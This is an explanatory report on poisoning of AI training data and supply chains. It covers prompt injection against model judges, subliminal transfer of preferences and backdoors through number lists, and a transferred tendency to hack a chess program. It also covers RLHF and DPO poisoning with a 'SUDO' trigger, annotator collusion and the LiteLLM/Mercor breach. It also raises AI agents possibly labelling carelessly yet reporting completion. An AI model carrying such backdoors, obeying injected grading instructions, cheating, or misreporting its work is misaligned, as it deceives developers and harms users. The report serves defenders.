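Some developers use a language model to grade documents, remove harmful examples or choose the better of two answers. This kind of judge can respond to the meaning of a text, which word counts miss. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on an existing poisoned dataset about Israeli dishes. Comparing word frequencies caught none of the poisoned examples, while a model judge given a description of the attack caught all of them.

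A language model used as a judge receives the developer's instructions and the text it grades as one sequence of tokens. A web page can include an instruction to give the highest mark, and the model may follow it. Security specialists call this prompt injection. It cannot work on a fastText classifier, which does not follow instructions.

The harm depends on what the judge is used for. If it filters web pages, a planted instruction lets in one more page. If it produces preference data, an instruction inside one of the answers could make it record the worse answer as the better one, and the developer's pipeline would then store the false record as genuine. Restricting the judge's output to a score does not prevent this, because the score is wrong. A developer can measure the weakness by adding such instructions to a sample of documents and checking whether their scores rise.

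### Teacher models

Synthetic data is training data that a model has written or rewritten. Developers use models to rewrite untidy web pages as clean prose, answer questions and compare answers. The model that writes the data is called the teacher, and the model that trains on it is called the student.

A teacher is a dependency even when the developer runs it on their own machines, because its maker chose its training data. If another company runs it, that company receives every document the developer sends for rewriting, and could change the model without changing its name or withdraw it partway through a job. People paid to write examples may also use chatbots, which can introduce a teacher the developer does not know about.

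If a teacher has an unwanted trait, the obvious remedy is to delete every example that shows it. Alex Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that this can fail, and named the effect subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment:

1. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
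3. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers and separators.
4. They train a student on the remaining lists. The student starts as a copy of the same model and never receives the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and less consistently in open models.

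### How much the training method matters

Feng, Springer and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), using the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 25,800 lists. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when they updated all of its parameters, and 87% of the time when they used the smallest version of LoRA, a training method that needs less compute.

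LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 parameters, full training can adjust a million numbers separately, while the smallest LoRA addition has 2,000. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest with medium-sized additions and disappeared with full training, and concluded that LoRA caused it. But they used the same learning rate for every size. Feng and colleagues adjusted the rate for each size and found that the smallest additions passed on the preference most strongly. Full training also passed it on strongly with 500,000 lists.

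Feng and colleagues suggest that a student model with many adjustable parameters and few examples can memorise the lists. A more restricted student must learn a simple change that fits all of them, and the teacher's preference may be such a change. The same dataset could therefore have little effect in one developer's training run and a large effect in another's.

Whether a student model shows a trait inherited from its teacher can also depend on the standing instruction it is given. Nief and colleagues trained a student to continue numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, using the standing instruction "You are ChatGPT". Under that instruction, 97.9% of the student's answers about its favourite animal mentioned wolves. Under Qwen's usual instruction, only 0.9% did, compared with 8.9% before training. A developer who tests a model under different instructions from those used in training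 could miss the trait.

### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer through numbers when the teacher and student came from different models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation, which relies on the teacher and student sharing a starting point.

In simplified form, suppose a model has parameters θ, and training gives the teacher its trait by changing them to θ + δ. If the change is small, the teacher's output for any input differs from the original model's by about Jδ, where J describes how the output responds to each parameter. Now a student starts from θ and takes one training step towards the teacher's output. With learning rate η, its parameters change by:

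Δ = ηJᵀJδ

To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by δ:

δ · Δ = η|Jδ|²

A square cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whether the input is about cats or numbers. If the student starts from different parameters, its J is different and the argument no longer holds.

Tang and colleagues tested how much of the starting point the teacher and student must share. They used versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters that differed in their initial parameters, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

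| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

The gain is the increase in the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's favourite animal. The effect can occur without a shared starting model, but it is then usually tiny. Many of the strongest results between different models came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

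Starting the student from a different model than the teacher's gives less protection if the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the tokens the teacher chooses. Tang and colleagues had students write their own text and learn from the teacher's probabilities for it. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

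### Backdoors and skills can pass too

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred a backdoor in the same way as a harmless preference for an animal. They trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a question included a woman's name. The teacher then continued lists of numbers, and the team kept the half of its answers that were most characteristic of it. They trained students from the same starting model on about 90,000 of these lists, which contained no names and no French. The students answered in French for 23.5% of questions with a woman's name and for none of the others.

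Those students learned from the teacher's probabilities. A student that trained only on the numbers themselves needed far more data. With 4.5 million lists, it peaked at 17.0% and fell to 8.5% by the end of training.

The team also passed on a tendency to cheat. They altered a teacher so that it hacked a chess program instead of playing fairly, then trained students on its number lists. The students tried to hack the game in 58.3% of attempts, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students trained on numbers from teachers without the tendency did so in at most 7.3%.

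Skills transferred only partly from teacher to student. Training on a teacher's answers to unrelated instructions raised a student's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with the teacher's 95.2%. A similar attempt failed when the student came from a different model family. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano scored 9.5% after training on answers from a Qwen teacher with the extra skill and 9.3% after training on answers from a Qwen model without it. Dubiński and colleagues present their results as proof that such transfer is possible and do not estimate how often it happens in commercial training.

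### Selecting data can be enough

A teacher model can pass on a preference by selecting training data, without writing any of it. Feng and colleagues also studied a method that filters existing preference data. The teacher scores each comparison by how much more strongly it favours the chosen answer after being told to love owls. A student trained on the highest-scoring comparisons can pick up the preference, even though other people wrote the answers for other purposes. The result depends heavily on the training settings, and the student barely changed under some of them.

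Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, changed a student model's reported favourite animal without using a teacher model. They generated random numbers with an ordinary program and chose which ones the student would not learn from. The best numbers to leave out differed between models, and even between versions made with the same recipe, so an attacker would need to know the model well. Long and Paulo call the result preliminary.

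These experiments suggest that relying on filters is a more serious risk, because someone who can only delete records might still be able to steer a model. Every remaining record would be genuine and match its original hash.

### What filtering and rewriting remove

Filtering and rewriting stop a lot of poison. In tests by Draganov and colleagues, a model judge given no details of the attack removed every example that contained the planted word "BadMagick", along with 6% of the others. A judge given the code behind another hidden message removed all 1,035 examples that carried it and none of the 1,035 that did not. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting stopped the crudest poison, but most planted claims survived.

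Phantom Transfer, a method described by Draganov and colleagues, is much harder to remove. In their datasets, a teacher model with a hidden preference for some subject gives short answers to ordinary questions, and no answer openly mentions that subject. A judge given an exact description of the attack flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers. A judge without that description flagged at most 1.2% of them, but 7.8% of a clean dataset.

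The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the preferred subject as its favourite after training on the remaining data. Removing 10% of the examples at random serves as the comparison.

| Preferred subject | 10% removed at random | Informed judge | Classifier trained on the poison | Every answer rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 34% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 56% | 24% |
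| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 0% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 36% | 52% |

Rewriting more than halved the effect for three of the four subjects but did not remove it. For the fourth, the United Kingdom, the effect increased. The classifier stopped only the attack about Stalin, even though the team had trained it on examples of the same poison, which a real defender would not have.

Phantom Transfer also works between model families, unlike most number lists. After training on data from Google's Gemma 3, Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 74%, but Gemma 4, from the teacher's own family, did so only 6% of the time. Feng and colleagues cite later research that found faint traces of the preference in the wording, which people and model judges can often identify. If so, the effect is closer to very subtle persuasion than to a signal in random numbers. A slant may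 be easier to recognise across a whole dataset than in individual answers, which would explain why the filters removed so few answers.

The poison has to make up a large share of the data. Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 poisoned answers mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000, so the percentage mattered here rather than the number. Their main datasets were entirely poisoned. An outsider who plants a few web pages could not reach such a share, but a compromised teacher model could poison all of a developer's synthetic answers if it were their only source.

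### When many developers use the same tools

*Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the field as a network in which faults spread through reuse. A flaw in a cleaning tool affects the datasets it produces, and a flaw in a model can reach the models that developers build from it.

A public filter lets an attacker test text in private before publishing it. Text that passes will probably pass for every developer who uses the same filter and threshold. If developers use different filters, the text has to pass all of them to reach every model.

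Many developers build on the same few families of open models, and some also use a model from the same family to write their training data. Subliminal learning is strongest under these conditions. If several students pick up the same trait from a shared teacher, comparing them with one another will not reveal it, because none of them will look unusual.

The same difficulty limits one proposed defence. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that compares several datasets for the same task and keeps a model from expressing traits that only a minority of them carry. If a developer bought datasets from five vendors and three of them used the same teacher model, that teacher's trait would be in the majority and the method would not suppress it.

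Correcting a shared tool can help everyone who uses it, but fixing a filter or replacing a teacher model does not repair the datasets that the old one already produced. To find those datasets, developers need a record of which model, and which exact version of it, wrote or selected each part of their data, and such records are rarely public.

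## What can the people who write, label and manage the data do to it?

An annotator can usually change only the records they work on, but an engineer with write access may be able to change the whole dataset. In experiments, poisoning about 1% to 5% of the preference comparisons changed the finished model. Nobody has publicly documented such an attack on a commercial model. Known problems at vendors are more ordinary, such as rented accounts and answers written by chatbots. The best-known case of insider sabotage, at ByteDance, involved training code.

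### Who does the work

Mercor, an American data vendor, has a network of more than 5 million experts who produce and check training data, mostly for leading AI companies. Its annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June 2026, according to Riley's *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (2026). Only about 30,000 people work for it in a given week, according to Mercor in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site Phoenix that draws on interviews with more than 30 data workers.

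Scale AI, a rival in which Meta owns 49%, runs a platform called Outlier. The Austrian privacy group noyb counts more than 900,000 freelance workers there and names Meta, OpenAI and Google among Scale AI's customers (*AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, 2026). Outlier treats the workers as independent contractors and pays them by the task (Rijo, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, 2026).

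*Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), from Germany's development agency GIZ, describes a workforce of millions. Most live in the Global South, where high youth unemployment and weak regulation help companies outsource the work cheaply. According to the news agency AFP, the sociologist Antonio Casilli found that data labellers are generally aged 18 to 30 and earn little for their level of education. Demand is growing for specialists in subjects such as mathematics and chemistry, and pay is much higher in the United States and Europe.

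Besides choosing between answers, some of these specialists write rubrics, which list in detail what a good answer must contain, and others write the ideal answer or explain the reasoning behind it. Some workers also collect data. Down (2026) reports in *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* that tasks for Scale AI included combing Instagram accounts and gathering copyrighted work.

The table shows what people in each role can typically change.

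| Role | What they can write to | Main check on them |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Labels and preferences for their own items | Other annotators' votes |
| Paid expert | Prompts, ideal answers and rubrics | A second expert's review |
| Vendor's project manager | Instructions, and the choice of which work to accept | The developer's spot checks |
| Subcontractor | Whole batches of records before delivery | The vendor's spot checks |
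| Developer's engineer | Pipeline code and finished files | Code review and limits on access |
| Volunteer maintainer | Releases of a package that the pipeline installs | Other maintainers and users |

A rubric can have more influence than a single label. If a developer uses the rubric to score a model's answers during training, one bad criterion changes the score of every answer to that task. An expert who wanted to favour a product could add a reasonable-sounding criterion that only that product meets.

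Maintainers sometimes misuse access they legitimately hold. In 2024 a developer discovered that a co-maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool used on many Linux machines, had hidden a backdoor in its releases. The co-maintainer had made ordinary contributions for about two years beforehand.

### From a false preference to a changed model

Developers often use preference data to train a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the reward model's estimate that a person would prefer A is:

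P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a large lead for A gives a probability close to 100%. Training raises the scores of the answers that annotators chose. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

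An attacker therefore has to corrupt the reward model first, and the fault then has to carry over to the model trained with it. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, found that the first step needed far less poisoned data than the second. They considered a malicious annotator who writes harmful requests, adds the word "SUDO" to each and marks the more harmful answer as better. The annotator's aim is a model that normally refuses harmful requests but complies with any that include the word.

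To simulate this, they altered Anthropic's public dataset of about 42,500 harmlessness comparisons, trained reward models on it, and measured how often each model scored the harmless answer higher. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

| Share of comparisons poisoned | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
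| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

When 0.5% of the training comparisons (212) were poisoned, the reward model scored the harmful answer higher more than half the time if the trigger was present. Its accuracy on ordinary comparisons did not fall.

To change the finished language model, an attacker had to poison about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, for models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The attacker has less control at this stage because the language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them without the annotator's input. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF tolerates some false labels because honest annotators often disagree.

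A share of 3% was enough if the researchers trained the language model for two epochs instead of one, or if the attacker poisoned only requests about murder. The murder backdoor worked poorly on other subjects. Since two epochs at 3% had less effect than one epoch at 5%, Rando and Tramèr conclude that the share matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees. This conclusion differs from Souly and colleagues' finding for pretraining and fine-tuning, but Rando and Tramèr did not systematically vary the amount of clean data.

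They also assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the developer used the same prompts in both stages. Both assumptions help the attacker. In the Anthropic collection, the annotator who wrote a prompt also ranked the answers to it. A developer could give these jobs to two different people, so that an attacker who wrote a prompt with a trigger could not also choose the harmful answer.

### Promoting a brand without a trigger

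In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a chosen name, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, favourably or unfavourably. They added new comparisons between answers instead of altering existing ones. Many of the new comparisons marked an answer with the desired mention as better than an ordinary answer. An AI model wrote the planted answers to resemble the originals closely, which made them hard to detect.

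The team added 3,500 poisoned pairs to 349,000 real ones (1%) in a collection of comparisons drawn from Reddit votes, and 2,000 to about 44,000 (4.6%) in Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness. They also put the planted answers into the data used to first train the language model how to respond.

The poisoned reward models scored a planted answer higher than the one people had originally chosen in 80.4% to 95.2% of tests, depending on the dataset and on whether the mention was favourable. They were as accurate as before on ordinary comparisons.

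The team then trained the language model using best-of-N. The language model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best one, and the language model trained on the chosen answers. After three rounds, the attack succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of name, attitude and dataset. The team counted a success if the desired mention appeared in at least 10% of the top-ranked answers and had become more common over the rounds. Negative mentions were harder to plant, and in five cases they appeared in at most 3% of answers.

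Misleading the reward model was therefore not always enough for the attack to succeed. The attack generally worked only when the reward model preferred planted answers at least 82.8% of the time. The reward model can reward a planted claim only if the language model writes it, and the attack succeeded in every case where more than 5.3% of the language model's answers already contained the desired mention before the first round.

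The most successful attacks would also have been the easiest to notice. In ten combinations, the favourable mention appeared in at least 95% of answers, even when it had nothing to do with the question. A real advertiser would want a subtler attack, which the team did not test.

The researchers suggest getting the reward model's data and the language model's first examples from different sources. When they used a clean reward model to rank the poisoned model's answers, it rarely picked an answer with a planted mention until most of the answers contained one. This defence assumes the attacker has not reached both sources, so two vendors that share a subcontractor would offer less protection than they seem to.

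### Reversing labels in a stored dataset

Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on stored comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies an attacker who can reverse labels in such a dataset but cannot add anything to it.

They worked with a simplified model that scores an answer by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight. Let d be the difference between the features of two answers, w the change in the weights since training began, and β a constant that the developer sets. The label o is +1 if the annotator preferred the first answer and −1 if they preferred the second. The error on one comparison is then:

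−log σ(oβ d·w)

Training follows the slope of this error. The slope with the original label, and with the label reversed, is:

original: −oβd × σ(−oβ d·w)

reversed: +oβd × σ(oβ d·w)

For any number z, σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, so subtracting the first slope from the second leaves:

change = oβd

Reversing a given label pushes training in the same direction by the same amount whatever the weights w are, so the attacker can calculate the push before training starts. To steer the model to chosen weights, the attacker needs to reverse a set of labels whose pushes together cancel g, the slope of the clean error at those weights. This takes at least |g| / 2β reversed labels, where |g| is the size of g.

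Finding the smallest such set is very hard in general, and sometimes no set exists. Yang and colleagues give conditions that rule out any attack with a given number of reversals. Roughly, the attack is impossible when the target is far from the clean model and the available reversals move the model only weakly or in many different directions. A developer could use these conditions to show that a dataset is safe against a particular target, but a dataset that doesn't meet them isn't necessarily open to attack.

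The team developed two search methods and tested them on the Reddit comparisons. In one test with 50 comparisons, both methods found the same seven labels to reverse. The model trained on the altered labels differed from the clean model by 0.224 on a measure of the distance between two models' answer probabilities. In the team's runs on this data, the attacked model was only about 0.012 from the target. The faster search took about 0.14 milliseconds.

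These were easy conditions for an attacker. The researchers built each target from label reversals they had already chosen, so a solution always existed, and seven of 50 labels is a large share (14%). In a large language model, the push from each label generally changes during training, so an attacker could not calculate it exactly in advance.

The attacker must also be able to see the whole dataset and pick any label in it. A single annotator can do neither, but a vendor's engineer might be able to. According to a 2025 analysis by Nika and colleagues, which the team summarises, an attacker who can only add comparisons needs a number that grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. A larger dataset does seem to offer some protection for this kind of training.

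### What three votes can and cannot stop

Vendors often ask several annotators to label the same item and keep the majority's answer. Suppose 10% of annotators collude, the vendor assigns items at random and three people vote on each one. The colluders control an item when they cast at least two of its three votes:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

A group making up 10% of the annotators would control 2.8% of items if a majority of three votes decided each label, compared with 10% if only one person labelled each item. With five votes per item, the group would control about 0.9%. With three votes, a group would need about 13.5% of the annotators to control 5% of items, but only about 4% to control 0.5%. Controlling 5% was enough to change Rando and Tramèr's finished models, though the comparison is rough because their attacker also wrote the prompts.

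The calculation assumes that honest annotators never make mistakes. Suppose instead that each one picks the worse answer a quarter of the time, as might happen when two answers are close. Without colluders, the majority of three votes is then wrong for 15.6% of items. If 10% of annotators always choose the worse answer, this rises to 24.8%. The colluders spoil an extra 9.2% of items, more than three times as many as the simple formula gives, because a single false vote is now often enough to change the result.

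Colluders who can choose their items do much better. Ten thousand items with three votes each require 30,000 votes, of which 10% of the annotators would cast 3,000. If they always vote in pairs, they control:

3,000 / 2 = 1,500 items

That is 15% of the dataset, compared with 280 items under random assignment. They could also use all their votes on one subject. If the dataset contained 1,500 comparisons about vaccines, they could decide every one of them. The other 8,500 items would be unaffected, so the overall quality figures could still look acceptable.

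Some projects may make this easier by letting workers compete for tasks. One Mercor worker told 凤凰网 that when managers announced new work, everyone dropped what they were doing and rushed to claim it. If workers on such a project can also skip items, a group could agree on which ones to take. Assigning items at random prevents this if the vendor also limits how many each person can decline.

Vendors can also mix in test items with known answers. These catch careless workers, but colluders can answer them correctly and lie only about their chosen subject. A better sign of collusion is a group of annotators who repeatedly agree with one another against everyone else. Prompts, rubrics and ideal answers each have a single author, so voting does little to protect them and someone else has to read them.

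### Answers written by chatbots

Data vendors sell human judgement, and the companies in the Phoenix feature forbid workers to use AI. Their staff describe keeping out AI-written material as a constant battle. One retail expert had to write requests that a model could not handle. After the time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, she turned off the monitoring software and asked Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT for ideas. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded AI-written. If it did, she had the chatbot make it sound more human.

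The few published measurements of how often data workers use language models are old. In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical research. They estimated that between 33% and 46% of the workers had used a language model. The study was small and covered one kind of task on one platform, so the rate at today's vendors could be much higher or lower.

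When annotators use a chatbot to label data, the developer trains on the output of another company's model without being told, with the risks that brings. Chatbot use also makes voting among annotators a weaker check on quality. If three annotators paste the same comparison into the same chatbot, they will probably agree, and the vendor will take their agreement as a sign of quality. Text detectors cannot catch this, because annotators record a preference with a click and leave no text to check.

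Working conditions contribute to the problem. Nearly everyone interviewed for the feature described rising demands, shorter time limits and falling pay as projects went on. A television writer turned off the timing software while he read instructions, then finished tasks without pay to seem faster. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, based on more than 50 interviews with contractors, also found that platforms cut workers' pay for overtime. A vendor that sets impossible time limits gives honest workers a reason to cheat, and its records will understate how long good work takes.

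### Rented accounts and false identities

Outlier bases pay on the customary wages in each worker's country, so an account registered in Spain or Canada earns far more than one in Kenya or India. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market that has grown from this difference. An account owner in a rich country passes the identity check, someone elsewhere does the tasks through a residential proxy in the owner's country, and the two split the pay.

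The reporters posed as buyers, sellers and account owners on Facebook and WhatsApp. One man offered to open an Outlier account using a reporter's Spanish phone number and identity document, and said he prepared ten false accounts a day. His WhatsApp group had about 1,000 members. A worker in Kenya said the owner of a Canadian account gave him half of its earnings. Some of this trade defrauds the buyers. Another seller took $100 for an account and then demanded $50 more without delivering it.

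Nobody has published the overall share of accounts that people rent or open under false names. The claims above come from sellers and workers, who may exaggerate. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification, and that it investigates suspicious accounts and closes them where necessary. One Kenyan organiser complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, which suggests that the checks catch some people but also that one person can run many accounts.

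The person renting an account may be better qualified than its owner and produce good data. Several of the Kenyan workers, for example, had experience on Scale AI's platforms. But account rental breaks the assumption that votes are independent. Someone who placed 40 accounts in a project with 400 workers would control 10% of the accounts, as in the example above, without persuading anyone to collude. A vendor that selects annotators by country, to capture local language or opinion, would also collect the wrong people's views.

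### The workers' case against intrusive checks

An identity check at registration cannot prevent account renting, because the real owner cooperates with the renter. A vendor can respond by repeatedly checking workers' faces and monitoring how they work. On 27 October 2026, noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, each on behalf of an Outlier worker, with data protection authorities in Austria (two), France, Italy and the Netherlands.

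According to Rijo, the complaints allege that Outlier put advertising and analytics trackers on workers' devices, made the workers repeat biometric checks run by a company called Persona, and did not answer their requests for their own data. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, adds that up to 19 trackers followed people while they worked. Some recorded keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Researchers at DiPLab, a Paris group that supported the complaints, found that someone could turn the recording into a video of the whole session.

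Scale AI says the claims are unfounded and inaccurate, and that Outlier tells contributors about its practices and gets their consent. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

The workers' strongest point is that much of this monitoring does little to verify identity. A face check can show that the account's owner is at the keyboard, but sending information to LinkedIn, Facebook or TikTok cannot. They also object that Outlier repeated the face checks without explaining why. Consent means less when workers would lose their income by refusing, and contractors have fewer protections than employees.

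Monitoring workers also creates security risks. Every tracker gives another company a view of the work, and a session recording could expose confidential prompts and answers along with the worker's behaviour. Collections of face videos and identity documents also attract thieves, and Mercor has had a data breach. A vendor could reduce these risks by checking faces infrequently and at random times, explaining each check, keeping only the result, and removing advertising trackers from the pages where people work.

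### Insiders with write access

Engineers can do more damage than annotators, since their changes can affect every record and they often know which checks the data will face. In the clearest public case, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed in October 2024, after rumours spread on Chinese social media, that it had dismissed an intern that August for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project. Chen reported in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* that the intern was on the company's advertising technology team.

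In an internal notice in November, ByteDance alleged that the intern, a doctoral student surnamed Tian, had tampered with code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. It then sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Wang and Jin reported for the Shanghai news site Shine that the Haidian District People's Court had accepted the case.

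In these statements, ByteDance accuses Tian of altering code and does not mention any change to training data. It describes the harm as disrupted training and wasted resources, so this report treats the case as an interruption rather than data poisoning. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), ByteDance said that he had affected one research project and no official products. SCMP's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million damages* reports that the company also rejected rumours that the sabotage had involved more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars.

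These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and ByteDance had reasons to play down the damage. Even so, the case shows that a junior staff member may have enough access to disrupt training for weeks. Someone with the same access and more patience could have altered the data that the code loaded, and would have had no reason to cause noticeable failures. A developer can make this harder by requiring a second person to approve changes to the pipeline and giving interns separate copies of the data.

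### AI agents as data workers

AI agents now do some of this work. They can label records, write filters and run whole pipelines, so one agent may have both an annotator's tasks and an engineer's access. An agent does not rent out its account or face financial pressure, but someone still has to check its output.

An agent's failures in data work could be hard to see. It could label records carelessly or write a filter that discards too much, then report that it has finished. If the developer used three copies of the same model to vote on each item, the copies would probably share the fault, so the 2.8% calculation, which assumes independent errors, would not apply.

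An agent might also work less carefully for some purposes than for others. To test this, a developer could give it the same records twice, each time with a different explanation of what the data is for, and have people check a sample of both sets of labels. A difference in the error rates would show that the stated purpose affects the quality of the work. If the agent does equally badly both times, the error rates won't differ, so the reviewers also need to check how high they are.

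## What happens when a company that handles training data is breached?

In the two best-documented breaches of 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to copy data, and there are no public reports that they altered any training data. In March, an attack on a software package reached Mercor, a data vendor. In October, intruders got into Fireworks AI, which runs and trains open models for other companies, and reached data belonging to Uber, Notion and Cursor. Both breaches interrupted work because customers stopped using the supplier.

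### From a security scanner to a data vendor

The chain that led to Mercor began with Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. The makers of LiteLLM, a Python library that connects applications to AI services, ran Trivy in the automated jobs that check and publish their releases. LiteLLM's chief executive and its chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), give this account in *Security Townhall Updates*:

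1. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a fixed version, so a scanning job ran a compromised one.
2. All the jobs shared one environment, which also held long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. The compromised scanner could read these, although scanning does not require them.
3. The attackers used the credentials to upload a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.82.7, to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026. They uploaded version 1.82.8 soon afterwards.

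Both versions searched the machine for cloud keys, SSH keys, database passwords and other credentials, and sent them to a server whose address resembled LiteLLM's. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that version 1.82.8 did this whenever any Python program started. On a machine that cleans training data, the malicious code could therefore run even if the cleaning scripts never used LiteLLM. The article attributes the attack to TeamPCP, the group that SecurityWeek linked to the TanStack attack in May.

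Accounts differ on when the packages were uploaded and how long they were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. But its warning to anyone who installed LiteLLM without specifying a version extends to 16:00, more than five hours after the first upload. Dholakia and Jaff explain that LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the packages by then, so the longer period is probably a precaution. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, says the packages were removed within hours of discovery. The Next Web dates the uploads to 27 March, three days later than LiteLLM does.

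Users who had pinned an earlier version of LiteLLM were not affected, because their installers never fetched the malicious versions. These users included everyone who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the program with the packages it needs. Other companies could have received a malicious version as an indirect dependency of another tool. The source code on GitHub did not contain the malicious code, so nobody could have found the attack by reading it.

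### What Mercor confirmed and what Lapsus$ claimed

At the start of April, Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. It told reporters that it had moved promptly to contain the incident and that outside forensic experts were investigating.

Lapsus$, an extortion group, claimed to have taken much more than Mercor had acknowledged. Smalley reported in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* that the group claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of data, while Nolan reported a claim of up to four terabytes. The group published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer Nolan's specific questions about these claims.

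The Next Web gives a breakdown based on court filings and the hackers' own claims:

939 GB of source code + 211 GB of user records + about 3,000 GB of interview videos and identity documents ≈ 4,150 GB

The figures add up to roughly the claimed total, but that does not confirm them. The article also reports that the data may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 current and former contractors and customers.

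The least certain step is how Lapsus$ obtained Mercor's data, which was unclear when Nolan wrote. Stolen cloud keys or database passwords could have let someone into Mercor's storage. Researchers at Wiz believed that TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$, which would explain how Lapsus$ got the credentials TeamPCP had stolen.

### How Mercor's customers responded

Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to The Next Web. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running, and Anthropic made no public comment. Besides personal data, the developers were worried about files that could show how each customer selects its data, what it tells annotators to reward and which abilities it is trying to improve. Reports that the thieves had taken such material were unconfirmed.

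The pause seems to have lasted. In July, Dina (2026) wrote in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that the breach had cost Mercor Meta's business. Mercor also faces a class action, filed in a federal court in California on 1 April, that accuses it of failing to protect the data of more than 40,000 people. Mercor can contest these allegations, which concern personal data rather than the quality of what it sold to developers.

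Mercor kept growing after the breach. Its annualised revenue more than quadrupled between September 2025 and June 2026. On 10 November 2026, its chief executive announced $750 million of new funding at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of October 2025 (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Investors evidently expect customers to keep buying, but they are no better able than anyone else to tell whether the data is intact.

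### Two intrusions at Fireworks

Fireworks AI discovered on 6 October 2026 that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The intruder had reached environment variables that were used in customers' evaluation jobs and held keys and tokens for other services. In its first bulletin, Fireworks reported no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data, according to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026).

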